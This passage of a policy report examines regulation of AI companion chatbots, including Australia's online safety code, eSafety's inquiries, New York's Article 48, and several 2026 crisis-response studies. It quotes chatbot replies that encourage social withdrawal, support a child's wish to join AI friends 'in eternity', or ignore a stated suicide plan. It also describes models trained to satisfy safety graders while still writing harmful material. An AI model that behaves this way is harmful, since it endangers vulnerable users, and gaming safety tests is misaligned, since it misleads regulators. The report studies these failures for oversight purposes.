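Opponents could still challenge the law before its main duties begin in July 2027. If a court struck down only the risk-assessment requirement, the law's severability clause could keep the audits in force. Auditors could still check the time limits and the crisis protocol, but they would no longer have the operator's assessment of what else might harm a child.

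## Australia's online safety code: risk assessments overseen by a regulator

Under Adam's Law, California's attorney general will normally see only an operator's own summary of its audit. Australia requires no audit, but its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can make an operator explain how it rated its chatbot's risks. This power comes from a code that the technology industry drafted.

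### How industry and the regulator made the code

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations are expected to write codes for their own parts of the internet. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registers a draft if she is satisfied that it protects the community adequately. Her office, eSafety, can also write a binding standard itself. According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, it did so in 2024 for child sexual abuse and terrorist material, which gave associations a reason to produce a draft she would accept.

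eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), or the Code for short, covers most companion apps. Four associations drafted it, representing telecommunications, digital platform, mobile and consumer electronics companies. The Commissioner registered it in September 2025 and it took effect on 9 March 2026.

eSafety can direct a company that breaks the Code to comply, and a company that disobeys risks a civil penalty. Fraser and colleagues put the maximum at A$49.9 million, while eSafety gives A$49.5 million. They call this arrangement co-regulation and prefer it to a statute written with little industry input, because companies know which safeguards are practical and the state can still enforce them. They accept that close contact may lead the regulator to adopt the industry's point of view. The Code's review process adds to that risk, since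 the same associations will coordinate the first review after two years.

### One companion service under the Code

The Code applies to a chatbot because of what it can produce, whether or not it offers companionship. It restricts children's access to five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, extreme violent imagery, instructions for serious violence, and "self-harm material", which encourages or gives instruction in suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. An operator whose chatbot could generate any of these comes under the rules for generative AI unless its controls make the risk "immaterial". Marketing the product as a productivity tool doesn't exempt it, though it might in New York. Companion features inside social networks need a risk assessment under a separate code.

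A small company whose users write stories with a fictional character, for example, must put its assessment method in writing and have people with relevant expertise carry it out. They consider what the chatbot can do, how many Australians use it each month, how many of those are children, and how the service is likely to change. The company then rates the risk that Australian children will generate each kind of material and records its reasons. The first assessment was due by 9 September 2026.

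The company's duties depend on the rating:

- If the risk is high, it must check that users are adults before they can use the chatbot or generate that material, and monitor whether the checks work.
- If the risk is moderate, it can choose between age checks and content safeguards. Content safeguards mean preventing the chatbot from producing the material, testing the model regularly and promptly fixing any weakness the tests reveal.
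- If the risk is low for all five kinds, none of the Code's 18 measures on generating material apply.

The story company might rate its risk for sexual material as high, because romance is its most popular genre, and its risk for self-harm material as moderate. It would then need age checks for sexual material and could use content safeguards for self-harm material. Asking users to state their age is not enough. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which sets the terms common to all the codes, accepts photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and a parent's confirmation, among other methods.

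The Code doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" risk numerically, and a company saves a lot of work by choosing "low". eSafety can demand the reasons for a rating and doesn't have to accept it, because the Code's criteria determine the correct one. It could easily challenge an assessment that ignored users' ages, but would have more trouble challenging a careful one that arrived at the rating the company wanted.

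An operator must also let users report harmful material, and have, or have access to, enough qualified safety staff. If any of its risk ratings is high, it must accept complaints about its own compliance, refer serious unresolved ones to eSafety, and review its reporting system at least once a year. Before making a change that would significantly increase a high risk, it must look for features or settings that could reduce that risk.

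The Code's text requires less than Fraser and colleagues say it does. They describe annual compliance reports and dedicated safety teams, but a company could use outside contractors for safety. It has to file a report only if eSafety asks for one, at most once a year and not before March 2027. In the report, the company must give details of the risk assessment and explain why its measures are appropriate.

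The content safeguards come close to a full plan-do-check-act cycle, but the Code sets no maximum failure rate, and harmful material on a service does not by itself prove a breach. The operator must still be able to show that its measures are reasonable, whereas New York's attorney general would have to show that an operator's efforts were unreasonable.

The Code does much less for a user in crisis. Someone who types "I want to die" has not generated self-harm material, and none of the 18 measures requires the chatbot to recognise the message or reply with a crisis referral. A high-risk service must provide information about counselling services, but this could be on a page the user never opens. Once a service has excluded children, the Code doesn't require it to stop the chatbot from producing self-harm material for adults. New York's Article 47 therefore requires services to do more for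 a suicidal adult, even though it has far fewer process requirements.

### Platforms that distribute AI models

The Code also applies to platforms where people upload and share AI models. Fraser and colleagues count Hugging Face, GitHub and cloud marketplaces such as Microsoft's Azure among them. These platforms don't need a risk assessment, but their terms must require customers to obey Australian content law. The platforms must also act against customers who break that law, for example by suspending their accounts, and give the public a way to report breaches.

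Small companion operators often depend on such models. Chub AI, a role-play service, told eSafety that members of online communities had fine-tuned every model it used. A distribution platform could suspend an operator's account for misusing a model, but the operator could keep running the model if it had already downloaded it.

### What four companion services told eSafety

On 16 October 2025, before the Code took effect, eSafety used a separate power to send legal notices to the operators of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how their services meet the government's general safety expectations. A company that refused to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

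eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports the answers, which cover July to September 2025. None of the four had robust age checks. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and Chai the equivalent of 6.5. Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it, though Nomi had only seven staff in total. Character.AI and Chai said they red-teamed all the models they were using, while the other two tested only some.

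Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, but Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not. Chub AI did not check messages for self-harm at all. These answers are also evidence about the American laws, because they show that three of the four companies were not making crisis referrals when the period ended, about five weeks before New York began requiring them.

eSafety also asked for the error rate of each detection tool. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi no longer recorded them for some tools and had never known them for others, and Chai rated its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured "recall", another name for the detection rate, although this concerned harmful material in general and not specifically users in danger. Required risk assessments might improve this record, but only if eSafety treats a missing error rate as a serious flaw.

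The answers are the companies' own statements. They are also weak evidence about the whole market, because none of the four notices covered a general assistant. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, only 8 per cent had ever used an AI companion, while 79 per cent had used either a companion or a general assistant.

### Which changes did the regulator cause?

eSafety announced in March 2026 that one company had left Australia and others had improved their services since receiving the notices. The dates and details support only part of that account.

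Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before the notices went out, so the notice can't have caused its withdrawal. The Code's registration three weeks before the block may have caused it, as may earlier contact with eSafety. The company had already blocked explicit companions in Australia in July. Some people may still have reached the service, because a message to Australian users had suggested using a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

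Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after American lawsuits. In early 2026, it introduced age checks for Australians and removed its chat function for Australian children. Australian regulation therefore explains the age checks better than it explains the ban on children chatting.

Chai said that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia. The Code is the most likely cause, because the change applied to Australia and the Code took effect the next day. A subscription will put off many children but isn't necessarily an age check, since a teenager might subscribe through a parent's app store account.

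Chai also began redirecting messages about certain harms, and it now promises crisis notices in its published protocol. The New York and California laws took effect during the same period, so these changes can't be attributed to Australia alone. Nomi gave its companions a hidden instruction to refuse to encourage self-harm and promised further age checks.

These changes suggest that companies respond quickly when a regulator asks specific questions and a deadline is near. Nobody has measured whether fewer children have come to harm as a result.

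### Enforcement under the new codes

By November 2026, eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* listed three actions under the 2025 codes. In May and June, eSafety acted against two unnamed generative AI services that lacked adequate age checks. It described the first as a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images, and said it had nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. This was an easy case because the Code automatically rates a service as high-risk if its main purpose is to generate restricted material.

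The third action, on 6 November, is more relevant to companions. eSafety found that an unnamed service covered by the related code for messaging and similar services had not carried out its risk assessments or explained its rating when asked. It acted within two months of the deadline for first assessments, much faster than New York City's department pursued missing bias audits. But checking that an assessment exists is easier than judging whether it is right, and eSafety has not yet published a case where it rejected an assessment as wrong.

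The list names no companion service and shows no fine or formal warning against one. But eSafety withholds some services' names on public safety grounds, so one of the unnamed services could offer companions.

### Comparing Australia with New York, California and OpenAI

Fraser and colleagues compared the Code with the New York law, California's SB 243 and the policies OpenAI adopted for ChatGPT in 2025. They looked at how each one restricts access and content, deals with unhealthy relationships, and holds the company accountable. The table follows their comparison but omits their incorrect claim that the New York law allows private lawsuits.

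| | New York | California's SB 243 | OpenAI | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and content | Crisis referrals; no age checks | Crisis referrals and limits on self-harm content; no age checks | Age prediction and content limits | Age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk |
| Unhealthy relationships | Reminders that the chatbot is an AI | Reminders, mainly for children | Responses to emotional reliance; alerts to parents | Few explicit measures |
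| Accountability | Attorney general can sue | Private lawsuits; published protocol; yearly referral counts | No outside enforcement | Complaints, reports on request, and penalties |

They consider Australia's accountability the strongest of the four and OpenAI's treatment of relationships the most advanced. OpenAI's policies cover emotional reliance on the chatbot as well as suicide, and include moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and alerting parents if a child is in acute distress. But OpenAI can change these policies whenever it likes. When users objected to a less emotional ChatGPT, OpenAI restored some of the intimate features while strengthening its safety measures.

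The paper's conclusion about accountability seems right for the laws it compares, even though the Code's reporting and staffing duties are weaker than the paper claims. The conclusion is based on the text of the rules, not on evidence that they reduce harm. One of the paper's three authors holds an honorary advisory role with eSafety, which the paper discloses. California has since added independent audits for large operators that serve children, an outside check that Australia lacks, while eSafety has better access to operators' own assessments.

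The weakness that Fraser and colleagues identify in Australia's Code is more serious. A teenager could spend every evening with an affectionate chatbot and stop seeing friends without the chatbot generating any of the five restricted kinds of material. They suggest that eSafety could address this by issuing safety guidance, which operators must consider when they assess risk. That might help, but the final rating would still cover only restricted material.

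They also warn that any process rule may turn into box-ticking, like the symbolic compliance seen in Facebook's privacy programme. A company could hire a qualified assessor and file a well-argued assessment, but test its model only on easy conversations. The complaints duty offers some protection, since eSafety may hear from users whose experience contradicts the assessment.

### A general duty of care

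Fraser and colleagues therefore want to add a general duty of care to the specific rules. Operators would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in their users' best interests, not just complete a checklist. They argue that companies profit when people come to rely on a companion, and that the law often imposes extra duties on those who benefit from other people's reliance.

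The main objection to such a duty is that operators wouldn't know how to follow it. Suppose a woman talks to a companion for three hours every night and says it got her through a divorce. Her best interests might require a time limit, a suggestion that she call a friend, or no interference at all. Two conscientious operators could disagree, and might learn the answer only when a court decided a case. Inspectors would struggle too, a problem Coglianese and Lazer warned about with rules that require only "appropriate" procedures.

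Britain faced this problem with its own online safety law. Fraser and colleagues say the law began with a broad duty of care but, under pressure for clarity, ended up with fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. They regard this as a failure, though a company lawyer would probably say the specific rules made the law usable.

The disagreement is about whether following the specific rules should protect a company from liability. With that protection, the company has no legal reason to address a danger the rules omit, such as the teenager's isolation. Without it, the company can never be sure it has done enough. Fraser and colleagues would limit the duty with established legal ideas such as reasonableness, and have regulators and industry keep improving the guidance, but they leave the details to later work. Courts regularly apply reasonableness in negligence cases, so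 vagueness alone doesn't make the duty unworkable. But they can draw on many earlier cases about drivers and doctors and very few about chatbots. For now, a general duty would work better as a backstop for serious neglect than as a guide to everyday design.

Australia's Parliament passed its own version, the Digital Duty of Care legislation, in late November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). It covers AI chatbots and requires services to address risks from their features as well as their content, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Faisal (2026), in *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*, reports that companies must act "as far as reasonably practicable" and carry out regular risk assessments, and that they face fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover. This duty is narrower than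 a duty to act in users' best interests, but much broader than the Code.

The government also accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, on relationships, which the Code does not address. It expands the harms the law covers to include chatbot conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Children may still use chatbots, and the amendment does not cover dependent adults. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reported that some critics called the proposal "Orwellian".

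Faisal also writes that the new duty replaces the industry-code model. If so, the Code's risk ratings may be replaced before anyone can judge them properly, because eSafety can't request the first compliance reports until March 2027. The act's first powers take effect in December 2026 and concern fake nude images and the removal of online abuse, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

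## Tests of how companion chatbots respond to users in crisis

Most of the companies that eSafety questioned could not say how often their detection tools made mistakes. Outsiders can learn a lot by testing the chatbots directly, and several research groups did so systematically in 2026.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most informative test of companion apps. It compares Character.AI and Replika with four general assistants. Most of the team works for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency, so the paper also shows that a public body can run such a test without the operators' help.

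### How to build a crisis test

To simulate users, Liao and colleagues wrote profiles of six fictional people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, using risk factors from a Singaporean study of suicide deaths. Each profile described the person's troubles, way of speaking and likely reactions. A language model then played that person, responding to the chatbot's latest message each time.

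The level of danger also has to be known, so each fictional person appeared in two versions. One wished to be dead but had no plan ("ideation"), and the other had an explicit plan ("planning"). Every conversation lasted 20 turns because most pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth.

Other researchers prefer a fixed script, in which every chatbot receives the same messages. This makes the chatbots easier to compare, but the scripted user can't respond to what they say. If a chatbot asks whether the user is safe, the next scripted message may still be a question about what to cook.

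A second language model, GPT-5.4, scored the replies by reading each transcript and judging how much danger the user was in and whether the chatbot had recognised it. It also checked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging contact with other people, and seven kinds of protective behaviour. A reply flagged as harmful kept that flag even if it also contained something helpful.

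Six outside experts checked the definitions behind these scores, but not the judge's verdicts on actual transcripts. They agreed on nearly all the definitions. The exception among the behaviours was "substituting professional care", which only four of the six accepted as defined. The disagreement matters because that category rose more than any other when companion users moved from ideation to planning, and made up about 30 per cent of the companion apps' harmful flags at the planning stage. Without it, the apps would still average about 13 flags per planning conversation, against fewer than two for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

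Finally, the test has to be repeated, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) asked each model every question 100 times. One model gave a direct answer to a policy question about suicide in only nine of those runs, so a tester who asked once would probably have concluded that it never does. Liao's group ran every combination of eight product configurations, six people and two stages ten times, for a total of 960 conversations.

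### Companion apps and general assistants compared

The researchers tested Character.AI's default model, PipQueak 2, with three characters. They used each product through its public interface, in the version ordinary users received between May and July 2026.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
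| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The threshold of five flags is more informative than a single flag, because some flags are debatable and nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one. Grok, for example, got a flag for telling the teenage girl that her feelings "are real and they matter", in a reply that also gave her two crisis lines. A counsellor might well say the same thing. Every companion configuration averaged 12 or more flags per conversation, which is much harder to explain away.

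Companion apps also did worse as the danger became clearer. They averaged about 11 flags at the ideation stage and 19 at the planning stage, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In one planning conversation, the widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika replied as if wishing her good night.

The findings on crisis referrals bear most directly on the state laws. Companion apps gave a referral in 5.4 per cent of ideation conversations and 17.9 per cent of planning conversations, compared with 82.9 and 96.7 per cent for the general assistants. The data were collected after the New York and California laws took effect, but they don't prove a violation of either law, because the fictional users were Singaporeans who sometimes wrote in Singlish, and an operator may show American users different safeguards.

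The paper doesn't establish whether the gap comes from the models, the characters' instructions or the rest of the product. Using one OpenAI model to grade another also risks bias, as the researchers acknowledge. That bias can't explain much of the ranking, since a model from a different company got the best result.

### Explicit and indirect signs of danger

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, May 2026) tested Replika and Character.AI on a wider range of problems. The researchers created nine fictional users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or ties to the misogynistic "incel" movement. Each one first exchanged small talk with the app to give the account some history, then went through nine risky scenarios of about 15 turns each. GPT-5 classed each reply as harmful or not, and its labels matched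 the researchers' own on 86.8 per cent of the 250 replies they graded by hand.

It classed 15.2 per cent of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, and 35.7 per cent of Character.AI's 1,586. Among Replika's replies to users with depression, none were harmful when the user had active suicidal thoughts, the one danger that every companion law names, and 6.2 per cent were harmful when the user passively wished to be dead. But 46.9 per cent were harmful when the user was withdrawing from other people, with replies such as "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." In several eating-disorder scenarios, more than 55 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful.

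That perfect score for active suicidal thoughts conflicts with what Liao's group found at the planning stage. Judging from the percentages, the score is based on only about 32 replies. Liao's group collected about 1,200 from Replika at that stage, so their result deserves more weight. The product may also have changed between the two tests.

A November study by Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, isolated the effect of indirect disclosure. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London and wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each containing five worrying details. A user with depression, for instance, mentions sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding friends while asking for help with everyday tasks. The five details either all came in the last of 21 messages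 or were spread out, with one in every fifth message.

Two of the support workers separately decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed on 15 of the 18 scenarios, and the researchers used the more lenient answer for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the final reply in more than 7,400 conversations.

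| Model | Met the standard, details together | Met the standard, details spread out | Suggested any support, details spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The last column makes the results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 look less alarming, because it shows that they usually detected that something was wrong but responded more weakly than the support workers wanted. The drop between the first two columns is still hard to defend, since the user had disclosed the same things in both. The grader came from the company whose models did best, but its scores closely matched those of a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing which kind of conversation they came from.

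Peart and colleagues point out that the New York and California laws apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A user who mentions five smaller troubles over an afternoon has expressed neither, so an operator could fail almost all such conversations and still comply with both laws.

Difficulties remain even when the user is explicit. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots in September. Each began with the user plainly stating suicidal thoughts, and 99.7 per cent of the first replies recommended outside help. The scripted user then refused it up to ten times, saying, for example, that she would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending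 it through nearly all ten. Of the replies that kept urging outside help, only 2 per cent asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

Nepal and colleagues accept that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeating a phone number ten times is not obviously better than asking whether the user is safe, which the Claude models did in nearly every reply. But people often refuse a crisis referral, and a test that stopped at the first reply would have given all 17 chatbots almost the same score.

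The near-perfect first replies may also depend on how plainly the user spoke. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in October on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. An earlier pilot, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, found a similar difference between replies to plain and veiled language. All ten therapy and companion bots it tested reacted to explicit statements about suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity".

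### What the tests miss

The designer of a test decides which users are in danger, but with real users no one can be sure. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) notes that past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide, that most AI systems have no access to it, and that even clinicians cannot predict with any certainty who will make an attempt. A test can therefore show whether a chatbot responds well to the signs it is given, but not whether it helps the people who would otherwise have come to harm.

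A 20-turn conversation is also very short for companion users. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from real people, including 110 participants who talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks. Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions and became more likely to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere, a change that no single-session test could have detected. The study's Character.AI and Replika users chose which conversations to donate, so those transcripts may not be representative.

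Many researchers test the model through a developer connection (an API) because it is easier to automate than an app. Both the November safeguarding study and the September refusal study used one. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, got special access from three large developers to compare their consumer apps with the API versions. It found that the apps were not generally safer, except that they displayed banners with crisis resources. API tests are therefore a fair guide to what the model writes, but they leave out the banner, which may be how the operator meets its legal duty.

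Tests of how chatbots treat children usually involve adults, or software, posing as minors. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat months before Liao's group tested it with users aged 13 and 17, so the service presumably took those accounts to be adult. The results therefore show what might happen to a child who gets past the age check, rather than what the operator offers children. Testing a product made for minors avoids this problem, though testers still have to guess how a frightened 14-year-old would write. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

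Companion apps can also harm users through features other than the chatbot's replies. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) manually examined every feature of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, including sign-up, paid features, cancellation and the notifications that arrived after 4 and 25 hours away. Two researchers annotated each app. The team recorded 87 instances of misleading, hidden or delayed information, and found designs in all five apps that pushed users to spend more money or time. They also raised concerns about privacy and consumer protection in the apps' terms and policies. They sent only a few messages to each character and did not score replies to a crisis, so the study has no failure rate to compare with the others. Its subject is closer to dependence, which a test of crisis replies would miss.

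Test results also go out of date, often without anyone outside the company knowing. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps and the models behind them change without public version numbers. If Replika replaced its model in August, their findings from May to July would describe a product that no longer exists. A regulator could require operators to publicly number each version and keep old versions available for retesting.

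### Did products improve after the New York and California laws?

General assistants have clearly improved in some respects at responding to users in crisis, but there is no good evidence that the laws caused the improvement. The evidence on companion apps is too limited to show a trend.

The closest thing to a repeated test comes from Transluce, which in August reported on more than 50,000 conversations between the same set of simulated users and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. However, Transluce compared models, not companion products before and after a law. The older models were available only through the API, without whatever safeguards the apps had once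 added.

Part of this improvement began before either law was in force. Platformer reported that experts found 39 to 52 per cent fewer bad replies to mental health situations from OpenAI's new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI released those results in October 2025, shortly before New York's law took effect. The company may have been preparing for the law, which the legislature had passed in May, but it was also facing the Raine family's lawsuit.

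In all five pairs of consecutive versions that Nepal's group tested, the newer version stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals from the user. In OpenAI's two pairs, the average number of refusals fell by about half. The developers may have decided that repeated referrals annoy people without helping them. If so, the change could even be an improvement.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, which predates the laws, covered 75 conversations with 25 chatbots. Only 7 of the 15 companion services had a content policy on self-harm, whereas all 10 general assistants did. Nobody appears to have repeated the test, so researchers have no later results for companion apps to compare with this baseline. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* followed chatbots for a year, but it covered general chatbots, used prompts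 largely about helping a suicidal friend, and came out before the laws applied.

It is tempting to compare the two 2026 tests of Replika instead, but they count different things. One found harm in 15.2 per cent of *replies*, and the other found five or more harmful flags in 76.7 per cent of *conversations*. If each reply had an independent 15.2 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 20 replies would be

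1 − 0.848²⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The published rates do not show whether the two figures describe similar or very different behaviour.

Even with a perfect before-and-after test, it would be hard to tell what caused a change in a chatbot's responses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, both laws took effect, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over several teenagers' suicides. A researcher who tested Character.AI in October and again in February would see the combined effect of these events, the press coverage, and any new model the company had installed. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes similar pressure on OpenAI and Google, which face several lawsuits over users' deaths and concern from state and federal regulators.

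Comparing states could help separate the effect of a state law from the effects of lawsuits and new models, which reach users everywhere. No study appears to have tested the same product on the same day from New York and from a state without a companion law. If users in New York received more crisis referrals, the law would be the obvious explanation. The law might have worked even without such a difference, because many operators probably release one version nationwide.

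The laws that take effect in 2027 offer another chance to measure whether regulation changes how chatbots respond. A researcher could run a fixed script from Colorado and from a state with no such law in December 2026, and again after Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January. Comparing the changes in the two states, as Bennear did for pollution-planning laws, would remove most of the effect of new models and national news. Only a few weeks remain to run the first round.

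### Measurable replies weaken one argument for process rules

Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation depends partly on results being too costly to measure. This premise is no longer convincing for a chatbot's replies to a user in crisis. Small teams ran hundreds or thousands of test conversations with products they did not control. Their automated graders usually agreed with human ones, and the differences between products were too large for a few disputed grades to reverse. A regulator could run similar tests and set a limit, much as food inspectors did for Salmonella.

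The argument works best for replies that practically every clinician would condemn, such as encouraging a suicide plan or helping to carry it out. It also works when a chatbot fails to give a referral after a user plainly states suicidal intent. It is much weaker where experts disagree, as they do about how often to repeat a referral. A fixed limit there would force every operator to take one side of that debate.

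Scores can also be reliable without being a valid proxy for harm. Coglianese and Lazer would accept a proxy that correlates closely with the harm itself, but none of these evaluations followed real users to see whether those who received better-scoring replies came to less harm. The connection is plausible enough to act on when a chatbot encourages suicide, but it is a guess when the chatbot politely suggests seeing a doctor.

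User dependence is difficult to measure with short tests of a chatbot's replies, because it may take weeks to develop and is affected by notifications and prices as well as replies. The argument for requiring operators to study it themselves therefore still mostly holds. A sensible law might require chatbots to pass a test of their crisis replies, and require operators to assess and review the harms that no short test can capture.

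### How many conversations a pass mark would need

Suppose a regulator wants to be confident that a chatbot mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 conversations with a user who expresses suicidal intent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, a chatbot that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time must have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean result:

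0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So the chatbot needs 299 conversations without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n conversations with no failures rule out any failure rate above 3/n.

By this standard, many published results are less reassuring than they look. None of Replika's roughly 32 replies to a user with active suicidal thoughts were harmful, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of harmful replies of 9 per cent. Nepal's group ran 150 conversations with each chatbot, enough to show at best that the chatbot's rate was below 2 per cent.

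A test that allows no failures can reject good chatbots. Over 299 conversations, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once. The regulator can fix this by running a longer test that allows a few failures. With 773 conversations and up to three failures allowed, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still pass only about 5 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1 per cent would pass 99 per cent of the time.

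These numbers assume that the conversations are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Running one script 300 times says a great deal about that script and very little about other users. Suppose the regulator uses 30 scripts and runs each ten times, and that the correlation between runs of the same script is 0.5. The 300 conversations then carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

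independent ones, which is enough to rule out only a rate above about 5 per cent. Writing more scripts helps much more than repeating old ones.

An overall failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. If a test mixes plain statements, hints, role-play and gradual disclosure in equal parts, a chatbot that fails 4 per cent of the role-play conversations and none of the others has an overall failure rate of 1 per cent. Proving that the rate is below 1 per cent in each category would take about 300 conversations per category without a failure, or 1,200 in total. This is feasible, since Peart's group of three ran more than 7,400 conversations.

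A 1 per cent failure limit may still be too lenient for the largest services. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT mishandled 1 per cent of them, it would fail about 12,000 people a week. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test conversations without a failure, and at that point the automated grader's errors would probably outnumber the chatbot's real failures. People would have to check every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

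### Training to the test

If a test score decides whether a product may stay on the market, its operator has a strong reason to train for the score. Juneja and Lomidze suggest that their harm classifier could serve as a reward when developers train a model, so that the model learns to avoid replies the classifier would mark as harmful. This could make companions safer, but it could also teach them to satisfy the classifier even in the roughly 13 per cent of cases where it disagrees with people.

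Almost all current chatbots respond to a plain statement of suicidal thoughts with a crisis referral, which early tests looked for and the laws require. Their responses vary widely when the user declines the referral or describes the same distress less directly. Developers may have trained them mainly on the case that everyone checks, although plain statements are also easier to recognise.

According to Axios, Transluce found that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in one response, for instance by urging the user to seek support while writing the suicide-related material the user had asked for. A test that checked only for a referral to support would pass that reply. The rubric from Liao's group would fail it, because a protective flag doesn't cancel a harmful one.

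Transluce published its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules so that others could check its work, but developers can also train their chatbots on this material. Liao's group restricts its dataset to verified researchers, which gives some protection but slows outside checks. A regulator could publish its scoring rules and last year's conversations while keeping this year's secret. Comparing a chatbot's scores on the two sets would then help show whether it had been trained to the test. If it handled 99 per cent of the published conversations well but only 85 per cent of equally difficult new ones, the regulator should rely on the lower score.

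The regulator could also use the method from the November study by taking a published conversation and spreading all of its worrying details over twenty messages. Operators would lose points if their models had learned to recognise the original wording rather than a person in trouble.

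## Rules that name the outcome: banned features and liability for harm

If outsiders can measure a chatbot's replies, a legislature can forbid the bad ones and let operators work out how to prevent them. New York did this for children in Article 48 of its General Business Law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 as bill S9051B. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), prohibits providing any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to a child, or to any user whose age the operator has not checked. It requires no risk assessment, written plan or audit.

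### What Article 48 bans

The table sorts the twelve features by what an operator must do to comply with a ban on them. A ban is prescriptive if the operator can comply mostly by removing something it built, such as a persona or a memory. It is an outcome standard if a chatbot might do what is banned even when its designers don't want it to, so the operator has to find its own way to prevent it.

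| The chatbot may not | Type of rule |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Prescriptive |
| Claim or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | Prescriptive |
| Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals | Prescriptive |
| Flatter the user | Outcome |
| Ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user | Prescriptive |
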